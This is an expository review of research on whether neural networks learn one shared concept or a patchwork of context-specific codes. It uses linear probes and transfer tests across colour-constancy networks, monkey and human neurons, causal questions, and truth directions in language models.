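Flachot and colleagues also looked for where in the network the correction happens. They trained a linear probe on each of DeepCC's five layers to name the chip, and computed the constancy index from the probe's answers. The index rose in nearly equal steps from the first layer to the last. A jump would have been more likely if the network had estimated the lamp's light and divided by it at one point. Without the patches, the index rose just as fast for the first two layers and then fell behind, so the network seems to start using the patches at the third layer.

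There is other evidence that DeepCC does something more elaborate than the division in the lamp example. Dividing a whole image by the lamp's true colour, which no real system would have, still left a median error of 2.9 units, while DeepCC's median error was zero. Light bounces off walls, so it differs slightly from place to place, and Flachot and colleagues suggest that DeepCC corrects for it locally. But DeepCC only had to choose from a list of chips, and every correct choice counted as an error of zero. An error of 2.9 is less than half the usual gap between chips, so rounding the divided colours to the nearest chip might have removed much of DeepCC's advantage.

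### The same answers from different codes

DeepCC and the ResNets all reached a median constancy index of 1 in the unaltered room, but they represented colour very differently. For each layer, Flachot and colleagues measured how differently the units responded to every pair of surface colours. They used these differences to map the colours in three dimensions, then fitted the map to the arrangement of the Munsell chips, which approximates how similar the colours look to people. The fit accounted for 91% of the variation in the first of DeepCC's two fully connected layers, compared with at most 53% in any layer of the other designs.

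Training did not reward DeepCC for this, because it penalised mistaking a chip for its neighbour exactly as much as mistaking it for a chip on the far side of colour space. The network's design seems to matter more than the task, since untrained ResNets with random weights already fitted the human arrangement poorly. In ResCC's last layer, three dimensions captured only 54% of the differences between colours, so ResCC used more dimensions to represent colour than human colour space has. Braun and colleagues showed algebraically that linear networks can give identical answers with different internal codes, and the same thing happened here in networks that had learned a realistic task.

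However, this comparison between networks can't show whether any one of them uses the same code under different lamps, because Flachot and colleagues averaged each colour's activations over neutral daylight and the four test lamps before drawing the maps. If a network represented red surfaces one way under blue light and another way under yellow, the average would hide the difference.

Another approach is to study single units. Researchers have long reported units in vision networks that respond selectively to certain colours, but many now doubt that anyone can fully understand a single unit. *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that an interpretation of a unit should be complete, falsifiable and relevant. It applies these criteria using artificial test images, natural photographs, and experiments that switch the unit off or alter the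 input. Interpretations of five units in three networks met all three criteria. Some of these units became active for one part of the spectrum, at least one responded to two parts, and others were suppressed by a colour.

Those tests are stricter than most, and they include causal evidence, which a probe can't provide. But a unit that is selective for part of the spectrum may still track the light reaching the camera rather than the colour of the surface. Such a unit would respond the same way to surface A under white light and surface B under yellow light if both reflected the same light to the camera. To show that a unit represents surface colour, an experimenter would have to change the lighting and check that the unit's response to each surface stays the same.

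### A network and people in the same virtual scenes

High scores on a common task don't show that a network corrects for light as people do. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues therefore gave a network and human volunteers the same task, in an indoor and an outdoor scene. Twenty volunteers, ten per scene, wore virtual-reality headsets and memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. The light then changed to one of five illuminants, and after a minute to adapt, each volunteer had to pick the original lizard from five candidates.

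The experimenters chose the candidates so that each pick would reveal how much correction had taken place. One lizard, R, had the same reflectance as the original and so was the right answer. Another, T, had a different surface, but under the new lamp it sent the eye the same signal that the original had sent under the neutral one. A person who made no correction would choose T. Two more lizards lay between T and R, and one lay beyond R. From many choices the experimenters inferred the colour that would have looked like a perfect match, and calculated

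constancy index = |T − Match| / |T − R|

A match halfway between T and R scores 0.5, or 50%.

The network was a U-Net, a design that combines fine detail with information from the whole image, and it predicted a surface colour for every pixel. It had first learned from other rendered images. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues then froze the part that analyses the image and retrained the part that produces the colours, using the unaltered versions of both scenes. They averaged the network's predicted colours for each lizard and used the averages to work out which lizard colour the network would have matched to grey.

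They then disrupted one cue at a time. They put the lizards on leaves that sent the same light to the eye under every lamp, or added a bright object that always looked neutral. They disrupted the scene average by either adding coloured objects or recolouring the scene to counteract the lamp. The table gives the change in the index, in percentage points.

| Disrupted cue | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
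|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local surround | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |
| Brightest region | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Scene average, objects added | −23 | −37 | −14 | −64 |
| Scene average, scene recoloured | −76 | −87 | −73 | −78 |

Recolouring the scene reduced colour constancy far more than any other change did, both in people and in the network. The large disagreement between them over added objects is partly due to the measurement. In that condition the network gave the five lizards almost the same colour, so tiny differences between them could change the index a lot. The brightest-region test was also weak, because the white object took up little of the scene and didn't appear in many of the network's images.

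Heidari-Gorji and colleagues take the match as a sign that the network, like people, may rely on relations between neighbouring surfaces and not on an estimate of the lamp. This is possible, and the network never had to output the lamp's colour. But the pattern of losses doesn't establish it, and nobody looked inside the U-Net to see what it computes. Gray World, a simple algorithm that only estimates the lamp from the scene average and divides by it, lost 85 points indoors when the researchers recoloured the scene, about as much as the network. Outdoors it lost only 15, but Heidari-Gorji and colleagues trace that to the green of the grass and trees, which happened to favour the algorithm under some lamps.

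The retraining also makes the network's high baseline scores harder to interpret. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues retrained it on the same two scenes under the same five lamps that they later used in the test, so it could have reached those scores by learning a separate rule for each lamp. The altered scenes were new to the network, and the drop in its scores there helps show which cues it uses, but doesn't test how it copes with an unfamiliar light.

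### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, learn from enormous collections of pictures and text. Few are trained specifically for colour constancy. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 of them on whether colours, sizes and shapes stay the same as conditions change. The models averaged 59% on colour and 72% on shape. Larger models did better, but model size accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in colour scores. Sun and colleagues ask whether the successes reflect a real invariance to changes in the light or only wide coverage in the training data, which is close to asking whether the models learn one concept or many.

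Later models do well on some related tasks. In *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026), people and twelve models saw a reference object and chose which of two others had the same material, so guessing would score 50%. The task tested gloss and metallic look, not colour. When the light differed between the reference and the two candidates, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 80% of the time and people 77%. When the shape differed instead, people did better, at 83% to 74%.

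The evidence on colour itself is harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to name eight colour patches under five illuminants, using eleven basic colour words. Their simplest score is the share of a patch's pictures to which a model gave its most common name for that patch. The models scored between 68% and 85%, but a model can score well by repeating the same wrong name. One small model reached 78% partly by calling nearly every warm-coloured patch brown.

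When Yue and colleagues kept only the patches that a model had named correctly under standard daylight, seven of the eight models tied at 73%. No more than three patches per model qualified, so the tie means little. With only eleven colour names available, a change of light may also shift a colour considerably without moving it into another category, so a model that doesn't correct for the lighting could still appear colour constant.

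In the same benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct was asked for the colour temperature of the light on 27 charts and answered 5,500 kelvin every time, although the true values ranged from 2,700 to 10,000. Yet its naming score of 85% was the joint highest. People can also judge surfaces without judging the light, and in them this combination would suggest that they correct for the light without estimating it. Broad colour categories, and wrong names that stay the same under different lights, explain the model's result at least as well.

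A model can also keep its answer constant by recognising the object. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear probes on the image-processing networks that such models use, and tested them on kinds of object absent from the probes' training data. The probes could recover an object's usual colour even from greyscale photographs. A model might therefore call a banana yellow under any lamp without correcting for the light. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found the reverse effect, where models gave identical colours different names depending on the object. People's colour judgements are also more constant for familiar objects. Testing whether a model corrects for the light requires objects that could be any colour, as in the room that Flachot and colleagues built.

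### Could a table of lamps do as well?

Even that room does not rule out a patchwork. DeepCC trained on about 250 lamps, with 28 held out. A patchwork with a rule for each training lamp could use the look of the walls to identify the most similar one and apply its rule, or blend the rules of several. It would do well on the 28 held-out lamps because they came from the same collection as the training lamps, and on the yellow and blue test lamps for much the same reason.

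The wrongly lit room also couldn't distinguish a table of separate rules for each kind of light from a single concept that adjusts to the light. With a table, the walls would trigger the rule for neutral daylight, and the network would misname the object just as it would with an adjusting concept. Removing the patches only shows where a network gets its information about the light, which it needs in either case.

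The red and green lamps are more useful. Under the red lamp, a table that used the nearest stored rule would correct for a light 7.9 units away from the real one, out of a total shift of about 10. Its constancy index should then be roughly 1 − 7.9/10, or 0.2. The same reasoning gives a little over 0.5 for the green lamp. These estimates are rough, because a lamp shifts some surfaces more than others, but DeepCC averaged 0.64 under red, far above the 0.2 expected from the table.

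A table that blends its rules is harder to exclude, because a mixture of several stored lamps may come closer to the red lamp than any single one does. A table that could also continue the trend beyond its last entry would in effect be an adjusting concept. A more telling experiment would test lamps at increasing distances from the training range. The nearest-lamp table's error should grow about as fast as the distance, while a blend's error should start to grow once the lamps are beyond the reach of any mixture. Flachot and colleagues tested only two lamps outside the range, both at the same distance from neutral. DeepCC's lower score under red fits a good correction that weakens in unfamiliar light as well as it fits a blend.

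Real cameras offer a related test, since their sensors respond differently to the same light. According to *White-Balance First, Adjust Later* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026), networks that learn colour constancy often fit the camera that took their training pictures and do worse on pictures from other cameras. So at least part of what those networks learn is specific to their training conditions. This problem did not arise for DeepCC, because all its images used the same simulated eye.

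If a network succeeded under distant lamps, its answers would be unlikely to come from a list of rules, but we would still know little about the code behind them. A network whose code changed sign under blue light, as in the earlier example, would pass every naming test that Flachot and colleagues ran, but a transfer test would detect the change.

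## Testing whether one readout works in every context

A transfer test trains a probe in some contexts and scores it in others, so the result can depend on which contexts the researcher holds out. Neuroscientists deal with this by averaging the score over different choices. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call this average "cross-condition generalisation performance" (CCGP) in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*.

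Suppose an experiment has several conditions, half with label 1 and half with label 0. The researcher trains a linear probe on some conditions from each half, scores it on the remaining ones, and repeats this for every way of splitting them:

CCGP = (1/n) Σₛ (accuracy on the held-out conditions of split s),

where n is the number of splits. Chance is 0.5. The usual check in machine learning is easier, because it holds back a few examples from every condition. A probe can pass that check without finding anything the conditions have in common.

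The parallelism score compares directions without transferring a probe. The researcher pairs each condition labelled 1 with a condition labelled 0 and subtracts the average activation of one from that of the other. Each difference vᵢ is the direction in which activations move when the label changes. The score is the average cosine between these directions, for the pairing that makes it highest:

PS = max over pairings of the mean over i ≠ j of (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

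A score of 1 means that the directions are parallel, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite.

Bernardi and colleagues found that a high parallelism score usually predicts a high CCGP, but the lamps are an exception. In the layer that holds the logarithms of the signal and the lamp, replacing surface B with surface A changes the four values by (0.41, −0.69, 0, 0) under every lamp, so the parallelism score is 1. But a probe that uses this difference as its direction ignores the lamp values. If its threshold is halfway between the two surfaces under white light, it classifies both as "not red" under the blue lamp and both as "red" under the yellow one, so its accuracy is 50% under each. A probe trained only under white light can't learn to correct for the lamp, because the lamp values are constant in its training data.

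### Codes in living brains

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys, 629 of them in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the rest in two areas of the prefrontal cortex. On each trial, a monkey held down a button and saw one of four images. The correct response was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses earned a reward for only two of the four images. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning, and the correct response to every image reversed. Once the monkeys had experienced the new rules with one image, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the change, so they must have inferred the new responses.

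Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. When tested on new trials from the conditions they were trained on, linear probes could recover most of these groupings, including many that matched no rule, reward or action. Very few groupings had above-chance cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which measures how well a probe works on conditions left out of its training.

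The two measures differed most clearly for the set of rules in force, which Bernardi and colleagues call the context but which is here the property that the probe reads. Just before an image appeared, a probe on one prefrontal area, the anterior cingulate cortex, identified the current rules with an accuracy of about 0.9, and the CCGP was about 0.8. After the image appeared, a probe on the other area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, also reached about 0.9, but the CCGP was at chance. Judged by probe accuracy alone, the two codes would have seemed equally good.

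When the monkeys made mistakes, the CCGP for the rules dropped significantly in all three areas, while ordinary probe accuracy did not. Bernardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the shape of the code matters for behaviour, but the data don't show that mistakes affected CCGP more than ordinary accuracy. In the prefrontal areas, ordinary accuracy dropped by almost as much (0.063 against 0.069 for CCGP in the dorsolateral area) and was measured less precisely. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that a large look-up table of possible trial sequences could produce the same inferences without any general code for the rules.

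Recordings from people show something similar. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in neurosurgical patients during a task that switched between two sets of rules without telling them, reversing every correct response. Of the areas recorded, only the hippocampus represented several task variables in a way that let a readout trained on some conditions work in others, and only after patients had learned to infer the change. Courellis's later thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025), describes the link between this code and the ability to infer as a correlation, which leaves open whether the patients needed the code.

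Learning can also make a code more general without making it easier to read within one context. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, probes could read an image's shape about equally well early and late in training. Over the same period, probes trained on one set of images became better at reading shape in another, and the correlation between neurons' preferences in the two sets rose from 0.15 to 0.48.

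A code can also be partly reversed between contexts. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a probe trained to read whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 on the position of the other prey. Swapping the probe's answers would turn 0.32 into 0.68, so the probe did pick up information about the other prey's position, but with left and right reversed.

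### A shared code that fails to transfer

A probe's failure to transfer between contexts doesn't prove that the network learned a patchwork. Let x be the value of one unit, y the context and c the label, each of them 0 or 1. If c equals x in both contexts, a probe trained on x in context 0 is always right in context 1. If context 1 reverses the code, so that c equals 1 − x there, the same probe is always wrong, even though x still determines c.

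In the reversed case, c is "x XOR y", which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. No linear probe given only x and y can classify all four combinations correctly. If the layer also holds a third value, z, equal to x XOR y, then z matches the label in both contexts, so the layer contains a shared code.

In context 0, label 0 gives the activation (x, y, z) = (0, 0, 0) and label 1 gives (1, 0, 1). A difference-of-means probe trained on this context subtracts the first activation from the second, giving the direction (1, 0, 1), which weights x and z equally. In context 1, label 0 gives (1, 1, 0) and label 1 gives (0, 1, 1). Both score 1 along that direction, so the probe can't separate them. A joint probe trained on both contexts by the same method gets the direction (0, 0, 1), which depends only on z and classifies all four activations correctly.

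In context 0, x and z always agree, so nothing in the training data favours one over the other. The result then depends on how large z is compared with x, which has little to do with whether the code is shared. If z takes the values 0 and s instead of 0 and 1, the transferred probe in context 1 gives label 0 a score of 1 and label 1 a score of s².

| Size of z (s) | Parallelism score | AUROC of the transferred probe | Accuracy of the best joint probe |
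|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no third value) | −1 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 100% |

The last three rows describe layers with the same shared code, and the transfer test gives a different verdict on each.

A reversal can also mean that the researcher has picked the wrong label. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, a linear probe for those labels was right 74% of the time. When researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs" (belonging to the opponent), a linear probe reached 99%. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's. A probe for black trained only on black's turns should therefore reverse on white's, even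 though the network codes the discs in one way throughout the game.

### What a joint probe can build for itself

Joint probes avoid that mistake, but they are too lenient because they can succeed on a label that the network never computed. In the example, z seemed to show that the network had computed the label. But a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when x and y are both 1, and subtracting twice its output from x + y gives x XOR y. A layer with random weights contains many similar nonlinear units, and a joint probe can combine their outputs into the label.

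In general, a linear probe can separate the average activations for n conditions under any labelling if those averages span n − 1 dimensions, the most that n points can span. Eight conditions need only seven dimensions, and a typical layer has hundreds or thousands.

Bernardi and colleagues saw this in a small network they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Joint probes on its last hidden layer, which had 100 units, could recover nearly all of the 35 ways to divide the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 0.96. These divisions include arbitrary ones, such as 1, 4, 6 and 7 against the rest, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned a concept. Only the two groupings the network had learned to report had a CCGP clearly above chance.

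A joint probe can also make a patchwork look like a single concept. Suppose a network has one unit for each of three contexts, and each unit is 1 when its own context holds and the label is 1, and 0 otherwise. A joint probe trained in contexts 0 and 1 can add the first two units and classify every input in those contexts correctly, because the sum equals the label. In context 2 both of those units are 0, so the probe gives every input the same score.

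The best test therefore combines the two methods by training the probe on several contexts at once, then scoring it in a context left out of training. Training on several contexts breaks accidental links such as the one between x and z, and the held-out context reveals whether the probe has only learned rules specific to its training contexts. In the XOR example, the joint probe reads z and will keep working in any further context where z matches the label.

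Even when a probe transfers to a new context, the meaning of that result depends on which layer was probed. For instance, a probe on the lamp patchwork's "red" output would transfer perfectly between the white and blue lamps. Success close to the output may show only that the network represents its answer the same way in both contexts. The held-out context is also new only to the probe, since the network may have trained on it extensively. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this about their monkeys, which had experienced all eight conditions many times.

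### How high a score could be

A probe that scores 0.7 in a new context may have found a great deal or nothing, depending on what was there to find. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes measuring every score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs, such as the wording of a sentence, already allows. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

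share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The Othello probe for black, white and empty squares shows how much the floor matters. The probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 46% for guessing. But a classifier that knew only which player had placed each disc, and ignored the rule that later moves flip discs to the other colour, reached 80%. With 80% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, the share recovered is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.3. Other published probes read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, because the role-played users were written to reveal those attributes.

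The ceiling, the best score possible from the data, can also change between contexts. *How High Is 0.6?* trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the studies' true effects differ. When the individual studies became noisier, a probe for the studies' total precision fell from an R² of 0.64 to 0.40 (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for). But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its lower R² is not evidence that the code broke down in unfamiliar conditions.

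These shares depend on how the floor and ceiling are set. A richer set of simple inputs would raise the floor. The ceiling usually can't be computed for language models, so *How High Is 0.6?* sets it to 1. A transfer test has a more practical ceiling, the score of a similar probe trained in the new context. That score shows how readable the property is there, so the gap between it and the transferred probe's score measures how much is lost by using a probe trained elsewhere.

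### Causal direction in a language model

Researchers have most often tested truth for transfer in language models, but a study of cause and effect shows more plainly how the choice of layer changes the result. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, short stories followed by questions about what causes what. They asked each question in both directions (does A cause B, does B cause A) and trained a probe to tell the directions apart, using questions from CLadder, a benchmark whose stories use real-world words. They then tested the probe, without retraining, on CounterBench, which uses nonsense words. Some CounterBench questions concern a cause and its direct effect, and others concern a chain of causes.

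| Layer | New CLadder questions | CounterBench, neighbouring | CounterBench, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Probes from layer 4 onwards all score about equally well on new CLadder questions, but their transfer scores vary by layer. Ding and Zhang describe the transfer scores as near chance up to layer 16. That is roughly right, though the 0.70 at layer 8 is higher than chance would normally produce on 160 questions. From layer 20, the probe transfers well. Their explanation is that earlier layers tie causal direction to the particular things in the story, while later layers separate the two.

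Ding and Zhang acknowledge that they chose layer 24 using the transfer scores themselves, which biases the reported scores upward. The bias is probably small, because transfer scores peak at layer 24 for both kinds of CounterBench question and are also high at the adjacent layers. Choosing the layer on one kind of question and reporting the score on the other would have given the same numbers. Probes trained on CounterBench itself reached 0.98 and 0.99 at layer 24. The transferred probe covered 72% of the distance from chance to those scores for neighbouring causes and 85% for chains.

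But chance may be too low a baseline. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the form of the question, and both benchmarks ask questions in two directions. In a related test, they trained probes on labels assigned at random to each cause-and-effect pair. These probes still averaged about 0.68 on the test stories, and 13 of the 31 pairs appeared in both training and test. The evidence is stronger that the probe wasn't simply detecting the answer the model was about to give. On CLadder stories that contradicted common sense, a layer-24 probe trained on ordinary stories was right 97% of the time, while the model's own yes/no answers were right half the time.

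The CLadder probe transferred poorly at layer 16, but that layer may still have a shared code that the probe missed. Training on commonsense and contradictory stories together barely changed the CounterBench scores at layer 24, but all of those stories came from CLadder, so mixing them could not remove correlations specific to that benchmark. A better test would be to train one probe on both CLadder and CounterBench and score it on a third source of causal questions.

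Another experiment by Ding and Zhang shows that training a probe can fail to find a code that two phrasings partly share. They rewrote 80 questions in five ways, including a passive and a Chinese version, and trained a separate layer-16 probe on each. Every probe scored at least 0.95 on new questions in its own phrasing, but the average across phrasings was only 0.67. The probe trained on the original wording scored 0.84 on the passive version, so its direction works fairly well for both phrasings and the layer does contain a partly shared code. The probe trained on the passive version scored only 0.50 on the original wording, which on its own would suggest two unrelated codes.

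Scores far below chance also need careful interpretation, because they can come from a misplaced threshold as well as from a reversed code like the one in the XOR example. Ding and Zhang trained a probe on a larger Qwen model, holding out two families of questions, and on one of those families the probe got only 2 of 24 questions right, an accuracy of 0.083. The correct answer to all 24 was "yes", so a misplaced threshold could produce this score without any reversal.

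## Truth in language models: one direction or several

A language model could have one direction in its activations that separates true from false sentences on every topic, such as the locations of cities or the meanings of Spanish words, and in every grammatical form, or it could have a different cue for each. To find out, researchers feed a model one statement at a time, usually record the activation at the end of the sentence, and train a linear probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. The contexts in these experiments are the topic, the grammar and any text before the statement.

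### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier that accurately classified statements as true or false from a language model's activations. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), the training data contained no negated statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that the classifier failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

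In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with simpler statements and three sizes of Llama 2. To locate the relevant activations, they ran a model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and copied its activations, one at a time, into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Copying the activations at the end of the sentence shifted the model's output towards "true". Probes trained on those activations transferred well between topics in the two larger models. For example, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly labelled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

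These probes detected more than how predictable a sentence is. After "The city of Paris is not in", "France" is the country the model gives the highest probability, so among negated statements the predictable ones tend to be false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true negated statements from false ones.

In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction that did so for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in layers after that. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the early layers represent something like "close association", which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

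Bürger and colleagues expressed this as an equation with two directions. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true in both plain and negated statements. The reversing direction, t_P, points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. They approximate each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.

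From this we can work out how a probe trained only on plain statements will behave. True and false plain statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe that uses the difference between the two averages takes t_G + t_P as its direction. Negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). Along the probe's direction, the gap between the average true and the average false negated statement is proportional to

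(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe therefore transfers if the general direction is longer than the reversing one. If the reversing direction is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the two are equally long, the average gap between true and false negated statements is zero.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from five of six topics, tested them on the sixth, and repeated this with each topic as the test set. In Llama 3 8B, the general direction scored an AUROC close to 1 on both plain and negated statements. The reversing direction scored close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German statements, although its training data contained neither. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in Gemma and Mistral models.

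### How the code changes between layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model, whereas Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, they showed the reversal described earlier from layer 4 to layer 10, but transferred well in the middle layers.

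The strengths of the two directions change along with this. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each accounts for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounts for more than the reversing direction, which is weakening. If we treat these shares as squared lengths and assume that the two directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the truth directions for plain and negated statements is (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38), or −0.58, at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same rotation in Llama 2. Poulis and colleagues conclude that having two directions is a stage in the model's processing, not a general property of how models represent truth.

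On a transfer test, a network seems to use a patchwork of context-specific classifiers in its early layers and one concept of truth in its later layers, at least for simple facts. But the result for the early layers changes if we change the label.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
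| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

The reading along the reversing direction is high exactly when the city and country match, so the early layers encode this match the same way with or without "not". The "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed fits this better than sentence polarity (whether a sentence is negated), which is what Poulis and colleagues say the early probes capture. None of the plain statements contains "not", so polarity alone could not separate the true ones from the false ones.

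Truth is then the match, reversed if the sentence contains "not". This has the same form as the XOR example. The early layers resemble the uncorrected signal from a surface, and the later layers resemble the signal after correcting for the lamp. So the reversed scores in layers 4 to 10 are poor evidence that the model has separate concepts of truth for plain and negated sentences, because we would expect the same scores if the model had not yet taken "not" into account.

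In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation of the failures on negation. They attributed the earlier failures to weaker models rather than to the probes, because simple probes worked in strong models. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions, for six topics and eight Llama models. The probes failed on every topic in the weakest models, Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and succeeded on all six in the strongest, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

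Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as success, and they tested one layer per model. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, where the probes transferred on four of six topics, they used layers 12 and 13. Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions about equally strong at layer 12, so testing a later layer might have made those models look more consistent. Stronger models may need fewer layers to take "not" into account, or Bao and colleagues may have tested them at a more favourable layer.

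### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also tested how far a truth direction carries over when checking a statement takes more steps.

| Task | What the model must check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France |
| F1 | One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
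| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece, followed by six cities |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
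| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Probes trained and tested on the same task became almost perfect in the early to middle layers for F0 to F3, but improved only in later layers for longer counts and arithmetic. F3 behaved like F2, probably because the model can check two cities separately without counting. Scores dropped when the list had three cities, and changed little more when it was lengthened to five.

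Truth probes transfer well between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the city statements in F0, F1 and F2. City statements and sums share almost no wording, so this is good evidence of a shared representation of truth. But the same probe did much worse on sums with two operations, and a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

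Transfer to counting also failed. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself scored 0.82, so the transferred probe's gain over chance was only about a fifth as large. Because the F4 probe did fairly well, Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to do the task can't explain the failure. But the F4 probe may have learned a cue peculiar to counting questions, a possibility they acknowledge for their probes in general. They also did not check whether the model itself answers the counting questions correctly. If it hasn't worked out the count by the end of the sentence, it can't represent whether the sentence is true along any direction, and the failed transfer would not be evidence of a second concept of truth.

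Adding an instruction also changed the truth directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0, F1 and F2, the truth directions with the instruction were almost perpendicular to those without it, and probes trained without it did badly on F0 and F1 at certain layers. But differently worded instructions gave similar directions. Instructions also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to F0, F1 and F2 without an instruction, but averaged 0.96 on them with one.

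The directions may differ even if the model represents the truth of the statement in the same way. After "Answer:", the model is about to reply, so a probe there may partly detect the coming "yes" or "no" rather than a judgement about the sentence. When Poulis and colleagues kept the opening question but left out "Answer:", the directions were again close to those without an instruction. A meaningless opening ("Green table running bright") followed by "Answer:" also moved the directions, though less than a real instruction did.

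### What comes before the statement

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used school science questions to test whether truth probes respond to statements that come before a claim. In Llama 2 7B, one probe trained on answers without any supporting statements gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 after statements that supported them, and 0.24 after statements that contradicted them. The probe's direction therefore reflects the preceding statements as well as any stored facts.

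The same probe also reacts to irrelevant text. On average, an unrelated statement moved its reading 0.90 times as much as a relevant one, and a string of random characters moved it slightly more than a relevant statement did. Training the probe on answers that came with supporting or contradicting statements cut these effects to a little over half the effect of a relevant statement. The first probe's direction was therefore part of the problem, but even the better direction adjusts poorly for context.

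Schouten and colleagues then changed the activations of the earlier statements in Llama 2 13B. When they pushed a statement's activations towards "false", the answers it supported looked less true along the same direction, by up to about ten percentage points, and the answers it contradicted looked more true. So one sentence's position along the direction helps determine the position of the next.

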